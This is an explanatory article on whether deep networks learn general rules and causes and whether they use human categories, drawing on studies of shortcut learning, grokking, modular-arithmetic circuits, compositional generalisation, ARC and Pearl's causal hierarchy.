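# Do deep networks learn general rules and causes, and do they use human categories when they do?

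## What do "abstraction", "causal generalisation" and "category" mean here?

A deep network is a many-layered mathematical function that gets its behaviour from examples. Programmers choose the layout of the layers and supply the examples. An automatic procedure called training then adjusts the function's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the answers come out right. Because no programmer writes down the rule the network follows, people can know its answers are right without knowing what rule produces them. Most current AI systems for language, images and speech work this way.

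A network that answers correctly on new cases may have learned a general rule, or it may depend on patterns that will fail elsewhere. If it has learned a general rule, that rule may be about things people have names for, such as objects, shapes and forces, or about kinds of thing that no person has a name for. Whether a network has learned a general rule and whether that rule uses human categories are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. An example with eight small numbers is enough to show the difference.

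### How training sets the weights

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed non-linear function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. The output of the last layer is the network's answer.

At the start the weights are random, and the answers are worthless. The training program takes an example with a known answer, measures how far off the network was (the error L), and calculates for each weight w the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the error would grow if that weight went up slightly. It then moves every weight a small step the other way:

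w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this with the next examples, for weeks or months with the largest networks.

The error depends only on the network's answers and the correct answers. Two rules that give the same answers on every training example therefore have the same error, so the examples can't determine which one the network learns. That depends on the network's design and on how training adjusts its weights. A learner's tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the same data is its inductive bias. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, describe it as the functions a learner tends to arrive at when it has to extrapolate from limited data.

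A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces in the middle layers, which lie between the input and the answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), early layers in an image network might detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns such as faces. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes in this way and can use for its answer.

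Researchers use the word "feature" inconsistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in the space of activity and parts of circuits among the things it has referred to. To clear this up, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow a distinction from philosophy between the vehicle, which is the part of the network that represents something, and the content, which is what it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Content is what matters for questions about categories, and it need not be anything familiar. Some researchers define a feature as a property that matches a human concept, but *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) objects that nothing guarantees such a match.

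### Eight numbers and three ways to sort them

Suppose the training examples are the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7, labelled "yes", and 4, 6, 8 and 9, labelled "no". Most people who remember some school mathematics will think of primes. A lookup table that stores the eight pairs also fits the examples, and so does the rule "ends in 2, 3, 5 or 7".

| Number | Lookup table | "Is prime" | "Ends in 2, 3, 5 or 7" |
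|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4, 6, 8, 9 | no | no | no |
| 11 | no answer | yes | no |
| 12 | no answer | no | yes |
| 13 | no answer | yes | yes |

The last-digit rule is as general as a rule can be, because it gives a definite answer for every whole number, without exception. It is a complete rule rather than an unfinished version of the prime rule, but it uses a category, the final digit, that whoever chose the labels never had in mind.

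Individual test results can therefore mislead. A tester who tries 11 and 12 on a last-digit network sees two mistakes and may wrongly conclude that it only memorised its examples. Another who tries 13 sees a correct answer and may wrongly conclude that the network has learned to identify primes. The last-digit rule and the true rule for primes give the same answer for 55 of the 90 two-digit numbers. Testers therefore have to ask separately whether the network has learned a general rule and which categories that rule uses.

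Something close to this has happened with real networks. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small transformers (the type of deep network behind most language models) to find the largest number that divides two given integers. With the integers written in base ten, a model got 84.7% of random pairs right, and Charton could state its rule completely. The model tested divisibility by looking at the final digits, which works for products of 2s and 5s, and answered with the largest such number that it had learned and that divided both inputs. It gave 5 when the true answer was 15, and 1 when the true answer was 7. In base two, where the final digits only reveal powers of two, it gave 1 for 15 as well. Nearly all pairs with the same true answer got the same prediction, right or wrong, so the model was following a consistent rule. The category could also change with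 training. With large bases and much longer training, some models suddenly learned divisibility by 3 and other small primes.

### Why a held-out test settles so little

The usual way to check a network is to set aside some examples at random before training and test it on those. This detects the lookup table, which has no answer for a number it never stored. It is much less likely to detect a rival rule, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples. If the source produces only single-digit numbers, only 0 and 1 are left to test, and both rules give the answer "no" for each. Even a larger test from that source could not distinguish the rules, whatever its size.

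Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a similar example with pictures. Their training images always had stars in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. A network could tell them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A plain three-layer network scored well on held-out pictures but dropped to guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned to use position. They call such a pattern a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on the training and test data but fails when conditions change. They also describe a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate to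 make its predictions.

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a network is trained on and the cases it is later given. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, distinguishes between generalising to new samples from the same population and generalising to a new population. The paper illustrates the second, harder problem with a picture of a lion on a city block, which people recognise at once but some popular image models do not. How a network behaves after a shift can depend even on the random seed that set its starting weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with equivalent performance on held-out data behaved differently on stress tests because of details like this.

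A drop in performance under new conditions does not prove that a network used a shortcut, though. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a model that scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on internal tests (on a scale where 1 means it ranks every diseased eye above every healthy one) and then got 64.7% of 68 cases right in a clinic. Those are different measures, so the fall is smaller than it looks. Healthy cases were also more common in the clinic, at 51% compared with 21% in the internal data. And photographs of the same patient had appeared in both the training and the test set. When each patient's photographs were kept in one set, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms fell from 0.931 to 0.623. That part of the problem looks more like memorising, as in the lookup table, than like using a shortcut such as the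 last-digit rule.

### Abstraction as a map to states

Abstraction, in the sense that matters here, means treating different inputs as the same because they share a state, and answering new inputs by that state. Vafa and colleagues give the exact form. Let X be the set of possible inputs and Φ a set of states. A map φ sends each input x to a state φ(x), and the answer depends on the input only through that state:

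y = g(φ(x))

For the last-digit rule, φ maps a number to its final digit, which gives ten states, and g maps four of them to "yes". The numbers 12 and 52 share the state 2, so they must get the same answer. For the prime rule, there are two states, prime and not prime. For the lookup table, φ(x) is x itself, so no two inputs share a state and the table gives no basis for answering a new case.

Reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, uses the same definition. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats an abstraction as a function that may discard information, and its central question is what to discard. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a partition of the set of inputs into classes whose members count as equivalent. "Category structure" means the choice of the function φ, which determines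 how a learner sorts inputs into kinds and which kinds it extends to new cases.

We cannot identify that structure from the way a network sorts its training examples. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) proves that grouping inputs purely by the answer they require gives the coarsest abstraction that keeps everything needed for the answers. For the eight training numbers, that grouping is {2, 3, 5, 7} and {4, 6, 8, 9}, whether the rule is about primes or final digits. The two rules give different answers only for numbers outside the list, a difficulty that the philosopher Nelson Goodman turned into a famous riddle about induction.

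Vafa and colleagues also supply two conditions for checking a network against a proposed set of states. The network respects state if inputs in the same state get the same answer, and it distinguishes state if inputs in different states typically get different answers. (Their own test requires this across many small new datasets, not on one task.) If the proposed states are "prime" and "not prime", the last-digit network fails both conditions, because 11 and 13 share a state but get different answers, while 12 and 13 are in different states but get the same answer. If the proposed states are "ends in 2, 3, 5 or 7" and "does not", the same network meets both conditions. A failed test therefore counts against the proposed states, but the network may still have other states of its own.

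Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, found that models learned a task through classes of numbers that hardly anyone would have proposed. The task is to replace an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2, repeat this until the result is even, then halve until it is odd again. Starting from 11, this gives 17, 26 and finally 13. They trained 56 models, one for each number base from 2 to 57, and accuracy ranged from 25% to 99.7%. Every model learned the task one class at a time, and each class consisted of numbers with the same binary ending, even when the model never saw numbers written in binary. The base-11 model's overall accuracy of 37% hides this pattern. It was almost perfect on numbers whose binary form ends in 001 or 1011 and got less than 1% of the others right. These endings determine how many times each of the two steps has to run. In over 90% of their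 errors, the models did the right arithmetic but ran a step the wrong number of times.

### Causal generalisation

Causal generalisation differs from abstraction, because a rule can be fully general and still fail when someone interferes with what it depends on. A network generalises causally if it correctly predicts what happens after interventions that were not in its training data. An intervention sets a variable from outside, as opposed to observing its value (the formal account of interventions makes this exact). In the pneumonia case, the metal token is a good sign of illness as long as hospitals keep to their usual practice. If somebody tapes the token to a healthy patient, the patient stays healthy, but the network's estimate of illness presumably goes up. Arithmetic has no causes in it, but the number example is a loose parallel. Eleven written in base eight is "13". The number is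 still prime, but a network that relies on the last digit changes its answer from "no" to "yes".

### Three grades of non-human category

A non-human category is a kind that a network uses and people do not. There are three rather different reasons people might not use it.

In the mildest case, people have no use for the category. Anyone can see whether a car's number plate ends in an odd digit, but hardly anyone cares, except in cities that ration driving that way. The last-digit rule and the hospital's metal token are also examples of this, as are the binary endings, although it took two mathematicians to spot them.

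Other categories are imperceptible to people, even though people can understand them. A dog can sort identical coats by smell according to who wore them last, but its owner cannot. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite having poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. Image networks can pick up fine-grained patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye, though an instrument or a computer may reveal them.

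The third grade is the ungraspable category, which no one can hold in mind even when every measurement is available. For example, a credit score might combine several hundred entries in a customer's record, many of which change the weight of others. A clerk can read each entry, and a computer can immediately identify the customers who score below a cutoff, but nobody can say what those customers have in common other than their low scores.

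Clear cases of this third grade are hard to document, because anyone who can describe one has partly grasped it. *Studying number theory with deep learning* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) describes a near case. Lowry-Duda trained networks to recognise squarefree numbers, which are those not divisible by any square larger than 1, and gave them only each number's remainders on division by the first 100 primes. The networks were right 70.64% of the time, while always answering "squarefree" is right 60.79% of the time. They had apparently learned to detect whether a small prime divides the number. About 41% of even numbers are squarefree, against 81% of odd ones, so guessing from evenness alone is right about 70% of the time. The principle is easy to follow, but Lowry-Duda found the exact combined effect of all 100 primes too difficult to work out. This seems best described as a category that people can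 grasp in outline but not in full.

Networks can also fail to learn a rule that is easy to explain to a person. Lowry-Duda's networks did no better than guessing at whether a squarefree number has an odd or an even number of prime factors. Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, proved that this should be expected of standard fully connected networks under a noisy version of ordinary training with realistic limits on its length and precision. As the numbers get longer, the chance that training beats a constant guess by any useful margin shrinks towards zero. The proof does not cover other designs, but Pozdnyakov expects them to fail too.

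### Who has cared about this

Psychologists have studied abstraction, the ability to learn a pattern in one setting and reuse it in another, since at least the 1920s. *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* (An, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to networks by testing whether a rule learned with one set of symbols helps with a set that shares none of them. Cognitive scientists can also compare networks with human learners.

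Philosophers of science approach the question of categories through the debate over natural kinds, which are groupings that reflect the world and not just human interests. W. V. Quine asked in 1969 why people's inborn sense of similarity fits the groupings in nature well enough for their predictions to come out right. If a network uses different groupings and predicts as well as people do, success in prediction is weaker evidence that human groupings are natural kinds.

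People who must predict how a network will behave in untested conditions have the most practical interest in these questions. *SHORTKIT-ML* collects examples from medical imaging, including networks that treated a chest drain as the sign of a collapsed lung. A drain is part of the treatment, so such a network is likely to do worst on patients who have not yet been treated. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out that average accuracy can hide such failures, because a model may do well overall but unacceptably badly on a particular group. Researchers can also miss such shortcuts when they look for them. In *Mask of Truth*, researchers covered up parts of medical images to see which parts the networks needed. The scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts on chest X-rays, but for glaucoma, an eye disease, the scores alone gave no sign of any.

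## Do neural networks learn general rules?

Some neural networks learn general rules. The clearest cases are small networks trained on clock arithmetic, because researchers have analyzed their internal computations and written down the rule they follow. Researchers have traced only parts of the computation in large language models, so more of the evidence for these models comes from tests on unfamiliar problems.

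### From memorising to a rule

Clock arithmetic, or modular arithmetic, wraps round at a fixed number. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 (mod 12). The table of sums is therefore finite, and a researcher can train a network on part of the table and test it on all the rest.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on part of the table for each of several operations, including division mod 97, and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so a network could not use digits or size. It had to fill in the gaps from the pattern of the other entries, as in a Sudoku. Trained on half the division table, the network got those entries almost perfectly right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved for 100,000 steps, then rose, and was almost perfect after nearly a million. They named this delayed jump grokking.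 Anyone who tested the network after 10,000 steps would have concluded that it had only memorised its examples, which was probably true at that stage.

Grokking did not happen with every operation. For x³ + xy² + y (mod 97), the network only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Addition mod 96 has the same table as multiplication of the non-zero numbers mod 97, once the symbols are renamed. Because the symbols are arbitrary, a network trained on that table learns one rule that people can describe equally well as adding or multiplying.

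### The rule inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition mod 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the other pairs right. It does so in four steps:

1. It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The network stores this angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
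2. It adds the angles, using the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.
4. It repeats this for several values of k, adds up the results for each c, and gives the answer with the highest total.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. They add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2 o'clock. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, so a little noise could produce the wrong answer. Using k = 5 as well fixes this, because each hour is then 150°, which puts 1 and 3 far from 2.

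| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead over the closest wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. The network's error rose sharply when they deleted any one of these cosines from the output, but fell by 70% when they deleted everything except the five cosines, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

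The researchers also tracked the rule as it formed. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes through the training data. The trigonometric rule then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, although performance on the test pairs hardly changed. After that, the network lost its memorised answers and test accuracy jumped. A network can therefore have partly learned a rule while it still scores poorly on the test.

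This rule holds throughout its table, but the network cannot apply it beyond the table because it has no input for 113 or any larger number. The network also groups numbers in unfamiliar ways. With k = 41, for example, the neighbours of 0 on the circle are 11 and 102. People have no use for such groupings when they add, so these belong with the mildest kind of non-human category.

Later work has found the same rule in other kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, which learned to add numbers presented as pictures. The model also grokked and used the same trigonometric identities. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a network trained on more complicated arithmetic, in which one neuron's activity almost perfectly matches the theoretical formula.

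### Why training reaches the rule

A lookup table also fits the training pairs, so some inductive bias has to favour the rule. Nanda and colleagues point to weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The rule needs smaller weights than the memorised table, so weight decay gradually removes the table. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. But weight decay can't be essential in every setup, because Power and colleagues left it out of their million-step division run. They found that adding it more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried.

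In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain which values of k a network ends up with. They proved, for a simplified form of training, that the possible values compete within each neuron. The value that starts out strongest and best aligned with the neuron's output comes to dominate, so the random starting weights determine which circles the network uses. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but the noise cancels when the network adds the signals of many neurons.

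Networks can learn a rule without the long delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, linked the delay to the overall size of the weights. They produced it on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally appear, and removed it on arithmetic.

A network's architecture also affects whether it learns general rules. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, to predict signals from systems such as the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. Each system had three underlying variables, which they mixed into ten noisy signals. With an extra layer that compressed its activity into a few values, the network could predict systems that were not in its training data. Without that layer, it learned the training data but failed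 on new systems. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the compression is necessary. However, the recurrent part's weights were never trained, and the network did best when the extra layer was as wide as the input, so the benefit may have come partly from having a trained representation at all.

### One algorithm or several?

Two networks can get every sum right but compute the answers differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition mod 59 and found that small changes in design changed the method the networks learned. They called the method that adds angles the "clock" and the alternative the "pizza".

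A pizza network finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For 9 and 5 on a clock face, this point lies between the centre and 7. For 12 and 2, it lies between the centre and 1. Both pairs add up to 2, and so does every other pair whose halfway point is on the line through 1 and 7. To find the sum, the network only has to detect which line the point is on. This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 10 and 4, because the halfway point is the centre, which is on every line. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with just one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

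McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks use versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and 10 is the only number in both sets. In the networks, the sets are approximate. Each neuron responds to answers that are close together on its own circle, and the correct answer is where these sets overlap.

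*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then re-examined the original clock and pizza networks. The activity feeding into the first layer of neurons after the attention step had almost exactly the same shape in both networks, and that shape matched the pizza form. The researchers conclude that the pure clock form does not arise in practice.

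Some of this dispute is about how much detail to use when describing a network. Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza network's score for the right answer depended heavily on how far apart the two numbers were, and the clock network's score much less so. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some of the same dependence inside the clock network. Both sides agree that the networks learned a rule that covers the whole table.

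### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three mid-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

In all three, the representation of a number places it on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and on a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this combination a helix. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point on the circle that repeats every 10, so this circle encodes the last digit. The circle that repeats every 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. Unlike the circles in the modular networks, these match categories that people often use.

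To check that the models depend on the helix, the researchers replaced a model's real activity for a number with the activity that the helix formula predicts. This replacement preserved most of the information the model needed for the right sum. The researchers propose that the models then rotate one helix by the other, as in the clock method. But they could not isolate the step where this happens, and they accept that the clock method may be one of several methods working together. The evidence for the clock method was weaker in Llama, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two.

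Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They found that a small share of neurons, about 200 per layer, is enough for correct arithmetic, and most of these respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and the model answers 158 because many of them raise its score. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind. They argue that the models depend on a "bag of heuristics" rather than on memorised sums or an algorithm.

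The two accounts are more similar than they seem, because each neuron in the modular networks also supports a group of answers, and the correct answer is where the groups overlap. A researcher who looked at those neurons one at a time might also have described a bag of heuristics. The modular case counts as a single rule because one formula generates all the groups and leaves no gaps. GPT-J clearly does have gaps, since it gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. Both studies used only numbers that the model reads as one unit, up to about 1,000, so neither can show whether the models extend their method to longer numbers.

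### Rules with variables

A rule such as "the third item repeats the first" has slots that any item can fill. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanisms that language models use to handle such slots. They showed the models a few sequences of arbitrary items in a pattern such as ABA, then had them complete a new sequence of new items.

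The researchers traced the models' answers to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Heads in early layers replace each item with a marker for its role, A or B. Heads in middle layers predict the next marker in the pattern, and heads in later layers find the item that matches it. When the researchers altered the activity of these heads, the models' answers changed as this account predicts. This is good evidence that the models use a rule over variables, although three-item patterns are among the simplest rules.

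An and colleagues tested a more complicated rule, the grammar of an artificial language. They first trained a model to translate sentences with one vocabulary, then gave it limited training with a second vocabulary, and tested it on sentence structures that the second round did not cover. T5, an early language model, scored 18.7% without the first round and 71.9% with it. When the first round used the same words but a scrambled grammar, T5 scored only 16.0%, so the benefit came from the grammar rather than extra practice. GPT-2 improved similarly, from 8.0% to 47.9%. The models' knowledge of the grammar was concentrated in a few attention heads in the middle layers and developed after a period of memorising.

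### Recombining known parts

People who learn a new verb can immediately use it in sentences they have never heard. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks would never acquire the systematic rules this requires, because they only learn statistical patterns. Rothschild (2026) concludes in *The New Associationism* that Fodor and Pylyshyn underestimated how much statistical learning can achieve, though he accepts that how well networks combine parts is still debatable.

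Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They introduced SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network has to translate into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. When they divided the commands at random into training and test sets, recurrent networks got over 99% of the test commands right. They then trained networks on all kinds of commands with other verbs, but on "jump" only as a one-word command. The best network translated only about 1% of the new "jump" commands, such as "jump twice", correctly.

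This shows a real difference from people, but the networks may still have learned a rule. In the training data, "jump" only appeared alone, so a network that treats it as a complete command, unlike "walk", fits every example. People assume that "jump" works like "walk" because they already know how verbs behave, but the networks had no earlier experience.

Lake and Baroni later supplied that experience in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small language tasks and changed the meanings of the words from one task to the next, so the network couldn't rely on memorised meanings and had to learn how to combine the words it was given. It then did about as well as people at interpreting instructions in an invented language and made very few mistakes on the "jump" commands. It still failed on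 SCAN commands that needed longer sequences of actions than any it had practised.

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) showed a language model 14 examples of how to break commands from the SCAN benchmark into parts and solve the parts in order. The model then got at least 99% of the commands right, including the long ones, compared with 16% when a more ordinary prompt just showed worked reasoning. However, the researchers had supplied the method of breaking commands down, and the model may have seen some of SCAN in training because it had been public for years. The result shows that a transformer can apply a rule for combining parts very reliably, but it is weaker evidence that the model would have found the rule without help.

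### Same or different?

Image networks were once well known for being bad at judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, found that standard image networks struggled with this far more than with spatial relations, such as whether one shape is beside another. The networks did worse as the images became more varied, which suggested that they were memorising particular arrangements.

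Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) overcame this weakness in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, using transformers already trained on very large collections of images. After further training on same/different judgements, some of them were almost perfect on kinds of images that this further training had not included. Training on shapes without colour or texture worked best, probably because it left fewer misleading patterns to learn. The 2018 failure was therefore due to how those networks were designed and trained, not to a limit on deep networks in general.

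### New puzzles and new proofs

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test whether a system can find a rule it has not practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with one grid from before a change and one from after it. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to extend each line until it hits a wall. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to old puzzles helps little.

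Chollet and colleagues (May 2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, reported that OpenAI's model o3 scored 3% on the second, harder version.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the still grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. The player must work out what each action does and what the goal is. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. Later models have done far better on both the second and third versions.

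A high score on puzzles like these is evidence that a model has learned a general rule, because a lookup table has no answer for a puzzle it never stored. The evidence is weaker if developers trained the model on similar puzzles. A high score also doesn't show whether the model uses the concepts a person would use, since solvers with different concepts can produce the same correct grid or finish the same game.

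AI-generated proofs are even stronger evidence, because a theorem can cover infinitely many cases, which no set of stored examples can do. Rothschild lists Mathematical Olympiad problems among those that neural networks now solve. The problems are new every year, so a model cannot look up the answers. They also require full proofs, and a proof is valid only if every step follows the rules of inference. A model that solves them is applying general rules to new problems, though its proofs do not show how the network represents those rules.

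### Familiar puzzles with a twist

Language models can also fail on problems far easier than these, especially when a problem looks like a famous one. In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles, with different answers from the originals. The leading models solved almost all the originals. On the altered versions, OpenAI's o3 got 59.7% right, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and OpenAI's older GPT-4o 29.5%. Models often gave the original puzzle's answer, with an explanation that no longer fitted.

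In one familiar riddle, a man calls his dog from across a river, and the dog arrives dry without using the bridge. The answer is that the river is frozen. In an altered version, the dog crosses on a hot day in heavy rain "without getting a single fur wet", and the intended answer is that the dog is bald. A model that still answers "the river is frozen" has grouped the two riddles by their general outline without taking the weather into account. This is the same kind of mistake as grouping numbers by their last digit when the task is to find primes.

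The bald dog is also a rather strained answer that some people would miss. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded 43 of the more open-ended versions to narrow the choice, in this case to a frozen river or a bald dog. A model could get the open-ended version wrong because the riddle is unusual or because it hasn't learned the rule.

Some of these failures seem avoidable. o3, which works through a problem before answering, solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o got wrong and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved. Among five smaller open models, instructions such as not to make assumptions about missing information raised accuracy by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. So at least some of the time, a model can solve the altered puzzle but gives the remembered answer unless something prompts it to work the problem out.

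The commercial models in this study came out between October 2024 and May 2025, when o3 was scoring 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The study's scores can't be taken to describe the models of late 2026. Since o3 did better than GPT-4o, newer models are probably misled by fewer of these puzzles, but high scores on ARC do not establish that, because ARC games are designed to be unfamiliar and have no famous answer for a model to repeat.

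## Do neural networks learn causes as well as correlations?

Neural networks can learn causes, but almost never just by observing what normally happens. They also need records of interventions, a way to intervene themselves, or assumptions that rule out other explanations of the same data. Language models get some records of interventions from text, because people write about experiments and their results. Researchers disagree about how much causal knowledge the models gain that way.

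### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels:

| Level | Example | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Is a customer who buys toothpaste more likely to buy floss? | The probability of Y, given that we observe X |
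| Doing | What happens to sales if we double the price? | The probability of Y, given that we set X |
| Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | The probability that Y would have been different if X had been, given what actually happened |

A shop can answer the toothpaste question from its sales records, but not the price question, because whatever caused earlier price rises, such as a shortage, may also have affected sales. For the second level, Pearl writes do(X = 1), meaning that someone sets X to 1 from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Everything else works as before.

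Suppose half of a town's summer days are hot and half are cool. Let Z be 1 on a hot day and 0 on a cool one. X is 1 if the ice cream kiosk sells out, and Y is 1 if the swimming pool is full. X and Y each equal Z with probability 0.9, and ice cream sales have no effect on how full the pool is.

On a hot day, the kiosk sells out and the pool fills up with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. On a cool day, both happen with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The average is 0.41. The kiosk sells out on half of all days, so

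P(Y = 1 given X = 1) = 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82

Now suppose that someone buys all the ice cream every morning. The kiosk sells out every day, but the weather is no different, so the pool is still full on only half of the days:

P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) = 0.5

A network that learns to predict Y from X will give 0.82. This is the best possible answer on any ordinary day, including every day in a held-out test, but it becomes wrong once someone starts buying up the ice cream.

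### Why more observations do not help

Three causal accounts fit the town's records of X and Y equally well. In the true one, the weather drives both. In another, X is a fair coin toss and Y copies X with probability 0.82, so selling out makes the pool fill up. In the third, Y is the coin toss and X copies it with the same probability. All three predict that both events happen on 41% of days, neither on 41%, and each one alone on 9%.

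| Account | Chance of a full pool when the kiosk happens to sell out | Chance of a full pool when someone buys all the ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Weather drives both | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Selling out fills the pool | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A full pool empties the kiosk | 0.82 | 0.5 |

The records are the same in every row, so a million more days would only make the 41% and the 9% more precise.

Recording the weather helps only if we also assume that the weather affects ice cream sales and not the other way round. Under that assumption, we can use Pearl's formula for a common cause, which takes the chance of a full pool in each kind of weather and averages these chances, weighted by how common each kind of weather is. Here that gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is correct. If selling out somehow made the day hot, and heat filled the pool, all three variables could have exactly the same records,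 but buying the ice cream would raise the chance of a full pool to 0.82. The records can't rule this out, and people dismiss it only because they already know that ice cream does not control the weather.

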